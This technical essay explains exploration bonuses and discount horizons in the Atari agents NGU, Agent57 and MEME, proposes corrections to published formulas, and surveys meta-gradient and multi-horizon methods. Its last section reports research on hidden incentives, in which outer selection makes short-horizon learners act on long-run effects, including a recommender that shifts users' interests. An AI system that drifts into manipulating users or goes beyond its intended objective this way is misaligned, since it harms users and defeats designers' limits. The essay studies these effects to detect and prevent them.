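On *Montezuma's Revenge*, NGU's most exploratory policy averaged 16,800 points and its exploitative policy averaged 10,400, although only the exploitative policy was trained purely to score. To score above about 16,000, the agent has to reach the second level, which requires saving two keys for the last doors. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explained that the exploitative policy would need to connect rewards with decisions made much earlier. The exploratory policy has a shorter horizon, but it earns curiosity bonuses along the way.

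The difference is uncertain because the exploratory policy's scores varied widely between runs (±6,800). But that policy, with β = 0.3, had the higher average on 11 of the 57 games, including *Zaxxon* (190,100 against 111,100) and *Robotank* (24.9 against 9.1) as well as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Always evaluating with the exploitative policy therefore lowers the score on some games. Agent57 instead chooses the policy based on its results.

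Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested a single-policy agent on the two-key problem, which RND had failed to solve. They gave the agent an exact description of its position, room, level and number of keys, and cleared its memory only after every third episode. Within each group of three episodes, the agent earned a smaller novelty reward for using its keys the same way again, so it tried other combinations of keys and doors. By the end of training it scored 14,660 points in the first episode of each group and 34,040 in the third, and it regularly reached the second level. When given learned descriptions instead, it didn't vary its use of the keys, probably because those descriptions represented the number of keys too weakly.

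This strategy extends over three episodes, although NGU's training sequences never cross the end of an episode. The memory carries information from one episode to the next. So the discount limits how far ahead the agent values novelty, but the design of the bonus can still produce behaviour organised over a much longer time.

### Agent57's longer horizons

Agent57 keeps NGU's bonus and 32 curiosity weights but changes the discounts, the network and how the agent selects an arm. It also trains on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80.

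The discounts now go up to 0.9999, which gives a horizon of 10,000 steps. The arms with long horizons have curiosity weights at or close to zero, so the agent gets several far-sighted policies for pursuing points, each with a different horizon. Using one very high discount throughout would not have worked. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 a discount of 0.9999, its score rose from −14,576 to −4,596 on *Skiing*, close to the human score of −4,337, but fell from 34,601 to 22,480 on *Private Eye*.

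The discount formula in Agent57's appendix contradicts the text around it, so an implementer can't copy it. According to the text, arms with small curiosity weights have high discounts and arms with large weights have low ones. The formula starts correctly at 0.9999 for arm 0, but drops to 0.997 for arm 1 and climbs back to 0.9999 by arm 6. From arm 8 to arm 31, it rises from 0.997 to 0.99997 when it should fall to 0.99.

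Two small corrections give discounts that fit the text:

- For arms 1 to 6, reverse the sign inside the sigmoid: γ_j = 0.997 + 0.0029 · σ(10 · (6 − 2j)/6).
- For arms 8 to 31, let the first coefficient shrink as the second grows, as in NGU's formula: γ_j = 1 − exp( ((31 − j)·log 0.003 + (j − 8)·log 0.01) / 23 ).

Arm 7 stays at 0.997. In the ICML version, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the range as 0.99 to 0.9999, which agrees with the corrected formula and rules out the printed value for arm 31. The corrections are still an inference, and the order of arms 1 to 6 is less certain than the rest. An implementer can compare the corrected values with the discount plot in the same appendix.

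| Arm | β_j | γ_j as printed | γ_j corrected | Corrected horizon in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.9970 | 0.9999 | 9,600 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.99845 | 0.99845 | 645 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.9999 | 0.9970 | 333 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.9970 | 0.9970 | 333 |
| 19 | 0.281 | 0.9997 | 0.9947 | 187 |
| 31 | 0.300 | 0.99997 | 0.9900 | 100 |

The error matters for anyone who wants curiosity to be short-sighted. The printed formula would give the arm with the greatest curiosity weight a horizon of 33,000 steps, and a steady bonus of 1 per step would be worth 10,000 on that arm instead of 30. The program would still run without raising an error, but printing all 32 pairs before training and checking that γ never rises as β rises would reveal the mistake.

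With the corrected values, only arms 0, 1 and 2 have horizons longer than 1,000 steps. Arms 1 and 2 also have small curiosity weights, but a steady bonus of 1 per step is worth only about 0.26 on each. The same bonus is again worth the most on arm 19, at about 53.

### Separate networks for points and novelty

NGU's single network has to learn values that differ greatly between arms. Its training could fail even in simple settings, especially when one reward was much larger, rarer or noisier than the other. Agent57 therefore uses two networks of the same design:

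Q(x, a, j) = Q_e(x, a, j) + β_j · Q_i(x, a, j)

Both networks take the arm's number as input. They train on the same stored sequences, Q_e on the extrinsic reward and Q_i on the intrinsic reward, and both evaluate the policy that picks the action with the highest combined value. Since each network has its own weights and optimiser state, it can adapt to the scale of one reward. The agent applies the curiosity weight β only when it adds the two outputs, so a larger β doesn't change the size of the rewards Q_i learns from. Both networks use the arm's single discount γ_j. The proof that they are equivalent to one network requires this shared discount.

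Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the split in a small environment called "random coin". An agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The exploitative policy should walk straight to the coin, while a curious policy should avoid it so that it can keep visiting new squares. If each new square gives a bonus of 1, then at β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, 200 steps of exploring are worth about 26, compared with at most 1 for the coin. A single network has to produce both values for the same screen, depending only on which arm it receives as input.

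After 150 million frames, the single-network agent's exploitative policy had more trouble collecting the coin the higher the largest curiosity weight was set. The agent with separate networks handled a much wider range of weights. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues noted that the conflict depends on the coin ending the episode. If play continued, both policies could start by picking it up.

The Atari game *Surround* has a similar conflict. Two players steer growing snakes, and trapping the opponent earns a point and returns the game to its starting position. A policy rewarded for finding new screens may therefore keep wandering instead of trapping the opponent. In notes to their videos, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggested instead that the exploratory policy loses a point on purpose to restart the game and see more varied screens.

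| Agent | Score on *Surround* |
| --- | --- |
| Random play | −10.0 |
| NGU | −9.3 |
| NGU with a bandit algorithm, one network | −7.6 |
| NGU with separate networks | 9.8 |
| Agent57 | 9.5 |
| Average human | 6.5 |

The bandit algorithm alone barely helped, even though it could choose the arm with β = 0, apparently because the single network had not learned a good policy for any arm. The game isn't hard for this kind of agent, since R2D2, which has no novelty bonus, scores the maximum of 10. The pattern was the same in *Ice Hockey*, where NGU scored −3.2 and Agent57 scored 63.6. The exploratory policy moved around the rink without trying to score.

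Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that separate networks didn't reduce performance on any of the ten games used in these tests, but their scores don't fully support this. On *Private Eye*, NGU averaged 100,314 points and the version with separate networks averaged 63,953. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the averages were 19,094 and 11,540. These averages come from three runs that differed widely, so separating the networks may not have caused the drops. The evidence that separate networks help is strongest in games where curiosity and points favor opposite behavior.

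### Two misleading lines in the list of settings

Both papers list 0.99 as the discount for intrinsic reward and 0.997 as the discount for extrinsic reward. In the equations, however, these numbers are the two ends of NGU's range of discounts. Arm 0, which receives only extrinsic reward, uses 0.997. Arm 31, which gives intrinsic reward its greatest weight, uses 0.99 for both kinds of reward. The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" may come from these two arms. In Agent57, 0.997 is instead the boundary between the policies with long horizons and the NGU-like part of the family.

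A programmer could follow the labels literally in Agent57, which has two networks, but not in NGU, whose single network predicts only the summed reward. Agent57 would still train if Q_e had a discount of 0.997 and Q_i a discount of 0.99 on every arm. But the weight of points relative to novelty would then double with every 98 steps into the future, which would bring back preference reversals and remove the guarantee behind greedy choice. These fixed discounts would also remove the long horizons that Agent57 relied on for *Skiing*. A correct implementation looks up one discount from the arm's number and uses it in both networks' training targets.

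## Letting a bandit choose the policy, and with it the horizon

NGU gives each of its 32 policies an equal share of play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argued that much of the experience from its exploratory policies is wasted once the agent has explored a game, and that no single horizon suits every game. Agent57 therefore uses a bandit algorithm, which they call the meta-controller, to choose a policy, and with it a horizon, for each episode.

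A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It learns only the reward of the option it chose, so it has to divide its choices between the best option so far and options it has rarely tried.

### How the meta-controller works

Agent57 runs a separate bandit for each of its 256 actors. Each one works as follows:

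1. In the first 32 episodes, play every arm once.
2. Before each later episode, pick an arm completely at random with probability ε.
3. Otherwise, pick the arm with the highest score, calculated from a window of recent episodes.
4. Play the whole episode with that arm's curiosity weight and discount.
5. Record the arm and the undiscounted total of task reward, and drop the oldest record once the window is full.

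The score in step 3 is

mean return of arm j in the window + 1/√N_j

where N_j is the number of episodes in the window that used arm j. The second term is a bonus for arms with few recent trials. The list of settings calls its multiplier "Bandit UCB β" and sets it to 1. It has nothing to do with the curiosity weight β.

The bandit's reward has to be undiscounted, because discounted returns from arms with different discount factors aren't comparable. One point per step is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999, so the bandit would favor arms with a higher γ even if they scored no better. The bandit's reward also leaves out the novelty reward, which would favor the arms that weight novelty more heavily. The bandit therefore selects whichever horizon earns the most points.

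The bandit needs a window because its arms change as the network trains. Ordinary upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms average over all past rewards. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that such methods can lose a great deal of reward when payoffs change abruptly, and that a sliding-window version comes close to the best possible performance. This guarantee doesn't directly apply to Agent57, because Agent57 simplifies the sliding-window version and its arms change partly because the bandit selects them for training.

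Each actor has its own bandit. Actors make random moves at different rates, from 40 per cent of the time down to 0.03 per cent, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reasoned that the best arm may therefore differ between them. For example, a policy that needs a long run of precise moves could score well with an actor that rarely moves at random and badly with one that often does.

The bandit's choices also determine what the agent learns, since each policy trains on the episodes it played. Because half of the choices are random, every arm gets at least 1/64 of an actor's episodes on average, which is half its share under NGU. An arm the bandit clearly favours gets just over half of the episodes.

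### The settings and a conflicting window size

| | Actors | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window | 160 episodes | 3,600 episodes |
| Random choices of arm | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Average random trials per arm in a full window | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The evaluator is a separate process that measures the agent's score and adds nothing to the training data. It alternates between training its own bandit for five episodes and playing five episodes with the arm that has the highest mean. It reports the average score of the latter five.

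The appendix to the Agent57 paper gives a bandit window of 90 instead of 160. It also lists the window sizes tried during tuning as 160, 224, 320 and 640, so 90 is probably an error or a leftover from an earlier version. A window of 90 would leave only 1.4 random trials per arm.

When episodes are long, the evaluator's window of 3,600 episodes may hardly slide. In 90 billion frames of training, each of the 256 actors plays about 350 million frames, or about 3,300 episodes of the maximum length. If the evaluator plays at the same speed, its bandit never fills the window with episodes of that length, and poor early scores count against an arm until training ends. A shorter window for the evaluator would be better in this case.

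### A worked example on *Skiing*

Suppose one actor's window on *Skiing* contains 60 episodes with arm A and 3 with arm B. Random play scores about −17,098 and the best possible score is −3,272. The lower half of the table rescales the returns so that these become 0 and 1.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes in the window | 60 | 3 |
| Mean return | −4,300 | −9,000 |
| Bonus, 1/√N | 0.13 | 0.58 |
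| **Score with raw returns** | **−4,299.87** | **−8,999.42** |
| Mean return, rescaled | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| **Score with rescaled returns** | **1.05** | **1.16** |

With raw returns, the bonus can't affect the choice, because it is never more than 1 for an arm that is still in the window, while the arms' means differ by thousands. With rescaled returns, the bandit tries arm B instead. The same formula with the same settings can therefore behave quite differently depending on how the returns are scaled.

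The original sliding-window method allows for this. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) gives its bonus as

B · √(ξ · log(min(t, τ)) / N_j)

where t is the number of choices so far, τ is the window length, ξ is a constant and B is a scale factor that the designer can match to the size of the payoffs. Agent57 drops the logarithm, which would have made the bonus about 2.3 times as large for a window of 160, and keeps the multiplier at 1 for every game. The paper describes the bandit's reward as the undiscounted return and mentions no normalisation. Anyone who reuses these settings should first check whether the code normalises returns.

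If it doesn't, nearly all the exploration comes from the random choices, which give each arm two or three trials per window. With so few trials, some arms will look better than they are. If all the arms were equally good, the one with the highest estimate would appear about 1.3 standard deviations better than its true average. The bandit then plays that arm more often, which brings the estimate down. An underestimated arm isn't corrected until its next random trial, which comes after 64 episodes on average.

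An improving arm can go unnoticed for even longer. Suppose arm B's three episodes scored −15,000, −15,000 and, after some training, −4,000. Its mean is −11,333, so it still looks far worse than arm A, although its latest run was better. The improvement becomes visible only when the two old results leave the window. Agent57 reduces this problem by running 256 bandits at once, some of which will have tried the arm more recently.

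The formula also divides by zero when an arm has no episodes left in the window. An arm reached only by random choices would have none 8 per cent of the time with a window of 160 and 24 per cent with a window of 90, so this happens routinely across 32 arms. The usual remedy is to treat such an arm's score as infinite, so that the next non-random choice tries it.

### Before the first points

The small bonus matters when all arms have the same mean. In a game where no policy has scored yet, every return is zero, so the arm with the fewest recent trials ranks highest. The bandit then divides episodes about equally among the arms, as NGU does.

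*Pitfall!* is harder because it also subtracts points. Random play averages −229, while R2D2 scores 0 by avoiding hazards. An exploratory policy that runs into hazards therefore earns a lower return than one that does almost nothing. Until some policy finds treasure, the bandit's non-random choices go to the cautious arms and exploration depends on the random half of its choices, which is a good reason not to lower ε on a game with penalties. Agent57 still did no worse than NGU on *Pitfall!*, with 18,756 points against 15,334, though scores varied widely between runs for both.

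### What the bandit added

In the cleanest test, which used no intrinsic reward, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 a family of policies that differed only in their discounts, and a bandit to choose among them. They compared it with an R2D2 that had a single discount and the same training loss. The scores below are percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and the average human is 100. The capped mean counts every score above 100 as 100, so an agent can raise it only by improving on games where it scores below 100.

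| Agent | Capped mean | Games above human | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2, one discount | 94.20 | 52 | 1,458 |
| R2D2 with the bandit | 96.93 | 54 | 2,358 |
| NGU | 95.07 | 51 | 1,360 |
| Agent57 | 100.00 | 57 | 1,933 |

By the published scores, the two games R2D2 gained with the bandit, *Skiing* and *Solaris*, account for about 85 per cent of the rise in the capped mean. The three games it still failed were *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, where the difficulty is finding rewards. The median also rose by more than half, so the choice of discount seems to have helped on many games the agent could already play. Agent57's median is lower than that of R2D2 with the bandit, which suggests that curiosity lowers scores somewhat on ordinary games, even when a bandit can turn it off.

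Agent57 passed the human average on 51 games within the first 5 billion frames. *Skiing* was the last game to reach that level, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attributed the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more, so the agent needs more data. Agent57 averaged −4,203 on *Skiing*, only 134 points above the human average of −4,337, with a spread of 608 between runs. That average is the highest point of the averaged learning curve, not the score at the end of training.

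### *Skiing* and *Solaris* have different explanations

The paper presents both games as delayed-reward problems and changes both the discounts and the length of the training sequences. The separate results for each change show that the two games needed different changes.

| Agent | *Skiing* | *Solaris* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2, standard setting | −14,576 | 6,566 |
| R2D2, training sequences twice as long | −10,784 | 52,501 |
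| R2D2, γ fixed at 0.9999 | −4,596 | 14,815 |
| R2D2 with the bandit | −3,851 | 67,306 |
| NGU with separate networks, no bandit | −19,818 | 44,771 |
| Agent57, shorter training sequences | −4,279 | 17,254 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 | 44,200 |
| Average human | −4,337 | 12,327 |

R2D2 scores much higher on *Skiing* with γ = 0.9999, which shows that the discount matters in this game. Adding the bandit and its longer horizons to NGU with separate networks also raises the score from below random play to above the human average. Longer training sequences help much less.

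On *Solaris*, most of the improvement comes from training on longer sequences. This multiplies R2D2's score by eight with the discount unchanged, and Agent57 loses more than half of its score when it goes back to shorter sequences. The player moves around a map looking for enemies and earns points only much later, in the fights that follow. Training on longer sequences gives a recurrent network more practice at carrying information from the search to the fights. NGU with separate networks also did well on *Solaris* without a bandit. So if R2D2 with the bandit also trained on the longer sequences, the bandit may have contributed little to its gain on this game.

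The Agent57 paper says that R2D2 with γ = 0.9999 beats the human baseline on *Skiing*, but the mean score in its table, −4,596, is slightly below that baseline. The spread between runs was 601, so an individual run may well have beaten it.

The paper also reports that using a discount factor of 0.9999 on every game makes R2D2 very unstable and lowers its final performance. The published scores for this setting cover only ten games, and how much harm they show depends on which version of R2D2 is the baseline. On *Private Eye*, the high-discount agent scored far below the standard setting but slightly above R2D2 with longer sequences, which reached 21,730. On *Beam Rider*, the score rose from 287,327 with longer sequences to 349,972 with the high discount, and scores on *Pong* and *Surround* stayed at their maximum. If the high-discount agent also used longer sequences, *Solaris* is the only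 one of the ten games where the higher discount caused a large loss. The results of R2D2 with the bandit across all 57 games better support choosing the horizon game by game.

### Which arms the bandit chose

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues plotted the arm with the highest return in the evaluator's bandit over the course of training. Three patterns appeared.

- On *Skiing*, the evaluator settled on a long horizon soon after the agent began to learn.
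- On *Hero*, it favoured a high curiosity weight and a low discount throughout.
- On *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, it began with curious, short-sighted arms and moved to far-sighted arms with little curiosity.

The Agent57 paper predicted the shift on the last four games. Exploratory policies with short horizons should make faster progress early in training, and less exploratory policies with longer horizons should overtake them once the agent has found where the points are.

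These plots can't show whether curiosity or the horizon made an arm successful, because the family pairs high curiosity weights with short horizons. In *Hero*, for example, the best arms had both. R2D2 with the bandit could choose a short horizon without curiosity, and it scored 49,340 on that game, compared with 114,736 for Agent57. That suggests curiosity mattered more, although Agent57's runs varied by 49,117. To separate the two effects, a designer could add a few arms that break this pairing, such as one with a high curiosity weight and a long horizon.

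A longer horizon can also change the strategy an agent learns. In *James Bond*, R2D2 with a single discount factor learned to complete the game, scoring about 30,000 points. With the bandit, which selected very high discount factors, it learned to delay the end of the game and keep collecting points, scoring about 140,000. An agent that gives very little weight to rewards several minutes away has little reason to delay the ending.

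### MEME

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that MEME, Agent57's 2022 successor, passed the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but MEME's changes to the policy family and the meta-controller are still useful to anyone building either.

MEME has 16 policies instead of 32. Their discounts run from 0.9997 to 0.97, and the largest curiosity weight is 0.1. The values below follow from the paper's formulas, with one correction. The discount formula contains γ_max twice, which would give all 16 policies the same discount, so the second γ_max should be the minimum discount.

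| Arm | Curiosity weight | γ | Effective horizon in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9997 | 3,333 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.9990 | 976 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.9974 | 389 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.9935 | 155 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 0.9700 | 33 |

MEME's most exploratory arm has a horizon of about two seconds, a third as long as that of its counterpart in Agent57. A steady bonus of 1 per step is worth 3.3 on that arm, compared with 30 on Agent57's. MEME's longest horizon is also a third of Agent57's, yet MEME averaged −3,273 on *Skiing* after a billion frames, almost exactly the best possible score. So *Skiing* doesn't need a discount as high as 0.9999, and learning with a long horizon doesn't have to take tens of billions of frames. MEME passed the human score on that game 721 times faster than Agent57, its largest improvement on any game.

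MEME changed Agent57's meta-controller in three ways. One central bandit now serves all the actors. It weights past results with its own discount of 0.999 per episode instead of using a window, so old results fade gradually. It also uses UCB-Tuned, which in its standard form adjusts the bonus to how much each arm's returns vary. Half of the choices are still random. The central bandit has an effective memory of about 1,000 episodes, about 500 of them random, so each of the 16 arms has about 31 random trials behind its estimate, compared with 2.5 for an actor's bandit in Agent57. The tradeoff is that MEME no longer chooses a different arm for each actor's level of randomness.

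The paper reports that the bandit's settings "did not seem to be very important" and suggests that this may be because of how MEME trains its policies. In Agent57, an arm that the bandit rarely chooses also gets little training. In MEME, half of the training loss goes to the policy that played the episode, and the other half is spread evenly over all 16, about 3 per cent each. A poor choice of arm then does less harm, because the other policies still learn from the episode. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

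MEME's published ablations (tests that take out one component at a time) also didn't remove the bandit or vary the range of discounts. MEME differs from Agent57 in its network, its loss, its use of stored data and much else, and removing the method that let new values spread quickly and stably through the network hurt performance most. The results show that an agent with a short-sighted curious arm and a long-sighted exploitative one can learn fast, but not how much the choice of horizons contributed.

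Unlike Agent57, MEME trains the weighted sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic outputs on a single target, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. The MEME paper acknowledges that the two outputs no longer have a strict meaning of their own. Someone inspecting the agent therefore can't rely on the intrinsic output as an estimate of future novelty. Anyone who needs that estimate would do better with separate losses. MEME performed about as well when a single output for the sum replaced the two.

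### Adjusting γ by gradient

A bandit can only choose from a list of discounts that the designer wrote in advance, and it learns one number per episode. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted γ continuously instead. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Update the agent's network on one batch of experience, using the current γ.
2. Measure the updated agent on a second batch, using a fixed reference discount γ′.
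3. Work out how a slightly different γ in step 1 would have changed the result in step 2, and move γ in the direction that improves it.

Step 3 is possible because the update is a smooth function of γ. If θ′ stands for the network's weights after step 1 and J′ for the loss in step 2, the chain rule gives

change in γ ∝ −(∂J′/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂γ)

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a chain of ten states, where every other step always gives a reward of 0.1 and the steps in between give random rewards that average zero. They let γ differ from state to state. It rose at the reliable steps and fell at the noisy ones, which cut the noise out of the return. In preliminary tests on Atari, they found no significant benefit from state-dependent discounts, so they used a single γ for each agent.

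They added the method to IMPALA, an earlier DeepMind agent, and trained it on 57 games for 200 million frames. The table gives median scores as percentages of the human score, for two ways of starting the test episodes.

| Start of the episode | γ fixed at 0.99 | γ adapted, γ′ = 0.99 | γ fixed at 0.995 | γ adapted, γ′ = 0.995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A point from human play | 144 | 233 | 212 | 268 |
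| A few idle moves | 192 | 281 | 257 | 276 |

Adapting γ helped in all four comparisons, by 18 to 89 points. But raising the fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 gained 65 to 68 points, so a designer who hasn't tuned γ by hand should try that first.

The network must also receive γ as an input. Otherwise, each time γ changes, its value estimates are still based on the old horizon. When Xu and colleagues left this input out, the median score fell from 268 to 183, below the 212 of the agent with a fixed discount. NGU and Agent57 give the network the arm's number, which serves the same purpose.

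The designer still has to choose γ′, and that choice limits how far the method is likely to lengthen the horizon. With γ′ = 0.995, a penalty 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.007 in the measurement used to evaluate γ. On a game like *Skiing*, lengthening the horizon would therefore do little to improve that measurement. Agent57's bandit avoids this problem by evaluating each arm on the undiscounted score of a whole episode. But the feedback is slow, because the bandit gets only one score per episode, and an episode may last 30 minutes.

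Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, extended the method to nearly all the numbers in the agent's loss function. Their full agent tuned 21 of them, including the discounts of two auxiliary policies that never act and serve only to improve the shared network. Its median score on Atari was 364 per cent, compared with 243 per cent for the agent without tuning or auxiliary policies. The acting policy's discount converged to 0.995, the reference value, so tuning mostly returned the horizon the designers had chosen. The auxiliary discounts kept changing and settled lower. Zahavy and colleagues cautioned that changes in these settings don't prove that the changes helped.

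They also varied the reference discount on five games. The self-tuning agent beat the untuned one in 72 per cent of the comparisons, but on *James Bond* and *Chopper Command* a lower reference discount hurt both agents.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaces the formula for the training target with a small neural network, which the agent adjusts by the same kind of gradient. The target no longer has to be a discounted sum. The horizon is also no longer a number in the settings, so researchers would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or from the targets.

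In principle, the same gradient could tune RND's γ_E and γ_I separately, using only the task score to measure success. Xu, Zahavy and their colleagues used only task reward in their Atari experiments, so their results don't show where γ_I would settle.

### Mixing horizons within an episode

Agent57 keeps one horizon for a whole episode, and the gradient methods on Atari slowly adjust a single discount factor. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, lets the balance between horizons depend on the state. The agent learns ten value estimates for the same reward, with horizons from 2 steps to infinity. A small network weights the estimates according to the current state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The weights are trained to reduce the prediction error of that average with γ = 1, so the final criterion is the undiscounted return, as in Agent57.

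The paper first measured how the best fixed discount depends on the task. An agent in a grid world had to collect 40 items from two clusters. A horizon of 16 steps worked best when the items lay close together, and 32 steps worked best when they were widely scattered. The best horizon was also longer when there were fewer items.

The agent then faced three tasks in a row, each for 4,000 episodes: collecting items, reaching a distant goal, and reaching a large prize before it disappeared and then collecting small rewards. On the first task, the learned weights went mostly to discounts that also did well alone. On the second, they did so in eight of the ten runs. On the third, the weights favoured discounts that do poorly alone in five runs. The agent still learned to get the prize, worth 36 of the 40 available points, in all ten runs, but it collected the rest less consistently.

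The test was small, and the agent stored its values in a table instead of a neural network. The researchers also reset its learning rate and random exploration whenever the task changed, so it didn't have to detect the change. Acting on a sum of values with different discounts can also cause the preference reversals that can occur in RND, even though there is only one kind of reward here.

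## Checking whether curiosity stays short-sighted

A designer can give curiosity a short horizon so that the agent has no reason to make long plans for novelty. Agent57's meta-controller seems able to undo this, because it picks whichever policy scores best and its rule doesn't favour short horizons. "Undoing" the short horizon could mean three things, each of which calls for a different response.

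### Three ways to undo a short horizon

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built the bandit meta-controller so that it could lengthen the horizon for task reward, and on *Skiing* it does. The change does not lengthen the horizon for curiosity, because the arm with the longest horizon has β = 0 and receives no novelty reward.

Curiosity in Agent57 stays short-sighted only because the published list of (β, γ) pairs has no arm with both a large β and a large γ. With the corrected discounts, the arms with β above 0.1 have horizons between 100 and about 240 steps, and those with horizons above 1,000 steps have almost no curiosity. If the list paired every β with every γ, the bandit could lengthen the horizon for curiosity. Under an arm with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9999, a steady bonus of 1 per step would be worth 3,000, compared with at most 53 in the published list, and the bandit would choose that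 arm whenever it scored the most points. Tuning γ by gradient on a curious policy could also lengthen the horizon.

Finally, the bandit scores every arm by the points from a whole episode. It can still choose a policy trained with a 100-step horizon more often because that policy's actions lead to points thousands of steps later. Changing the list of pairs doesn't prevent this.

### A short-sighted learner under long-run selection

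Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of selection using a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 at that step and raises it by 1 at the next.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
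| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return only when γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is behaving as though future reward counted.

The learner had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. A basic policy-gradient method trained that number only on the present reward. The learner couldn't observe its previous action.

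The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After every T steps, it replaced the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent, including their learned parameters, and randomly changed the learning rates. A learner's score was its reward on the last of those T steps. Each learner still trained with γ = 0.

The learners almost always ended up defecting without population-based training, but with it they often cooperated more than they defected, especially in large populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with short intervals. Short intervals allow more rounds of selection, and large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

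Cooperation appeared even with T = 1, when selection uses the reward from a single step. The paper's appendix explains this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the procedure replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy also earns 0.5, because it inherits a game in which the last move was cooperative, but the original defector earns −0.5. After that both defectors earn −0.5, less than the cooperators. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so selection on present reward still favours it.

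Two control experiments separated the possible causes. The first replaced population-based training with a policy-gradient method that summed reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only for T above 1, as expected from a longer horizon. The second used ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer process. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. This failure occurred only when training started with one artificial memory of defecting and a first state that counted as cooperative. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

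Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with accuracy below 60 per cent, however, population-based training caused less drift.

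Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. In the dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without population-based training, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with 10 learners and T = 1. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. It had no clear effect on the drift in the news simulation, where the copies of the environment diverged, so the best behaviour in one could be wrong in another.

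### How far the comparison with Agent57 goes

Agent57 has the same basic structure. Each arm learns with its own γ_j, while the bandit scores it on undiscounted points. Suppose an arm with a 100-step horizon happens to take an early action that earns points 5,000 steps later. The arm's own values effectively exclude those points, but its bandit score includes them. The bandit can then give that arm more than half of the episodes. On *Hero*, the evaluator favoured arms with short horizons throughout training, but the results don't show that long-run effects were the reason.

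Population-based training, however, copies a winner's parameters over a loser's, so a cooperative habit can spread faster than training removes it. Agent57's bandit gives a winning arm more experience without copying its parameters. The arm keeps training towards its own short-horizon target, which may well erase the habit that made it win. The bandit also has only 32 arms to choose from. The Q-learning failure seems less likely too, because Agent57's networks receive the previous action as an input, and that was the only information the learner lacked in this dilemma.

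Neither paper tests a bandit that selects among discounts, so nobody knows whether Agent57's bandit would produce cooperation in the dilemma. Finding out would take little compute. Someone could train 32 learners with γ = 0, let the bandit choose one for each 100-step episode, score each choice by the episode's total reward and count how often the chosen learner cooperates.

Context swapping would suit Agent57 poorly. If arms changed games every few steps, the bandit couldn't attribute a whole episode to any single arm, and it would lose the feedback that leads it to choose a long horizon on *Skiing*.

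Setting the discounts by hand also involves selection. Burda and colleagues chose γ_I = 0.99 after comparing the performance of complete training runs, which is a slower version of the selection the bandit makes every episode. Selection over a few settings is much weaker than selection over a thousand learners, but any search that keeps the highest-scoring agent applies some of the same pressure.

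### What a short γ_I never limits

A low γ_I reduces the value of novelty for its own sake, but not the value of information that helps the agent earn points. Suppose one of two doors, 600 steps ahead, leads to a point, and the agent can take a 200-step detour to read a sign that identifies the correct door. If it skips the sign, it has a 50% chance of getting the point, which is worth 0.5 × 0.999^600 = 0.27 at γ_E = 0.999. If it reads the sign, it gets the point for certain but later, which is worth 0.999^800 = 0.45. An agent that can remember the sign therefore gains by making the detour, even with β = 0. With γ_E = 0.99, guessing is worth 0.0012 and reading the sign 0.0003, so the agent would guess. Only the task horizon controls this kind of information-seeking, and designers lengthen that horizon on purpose.

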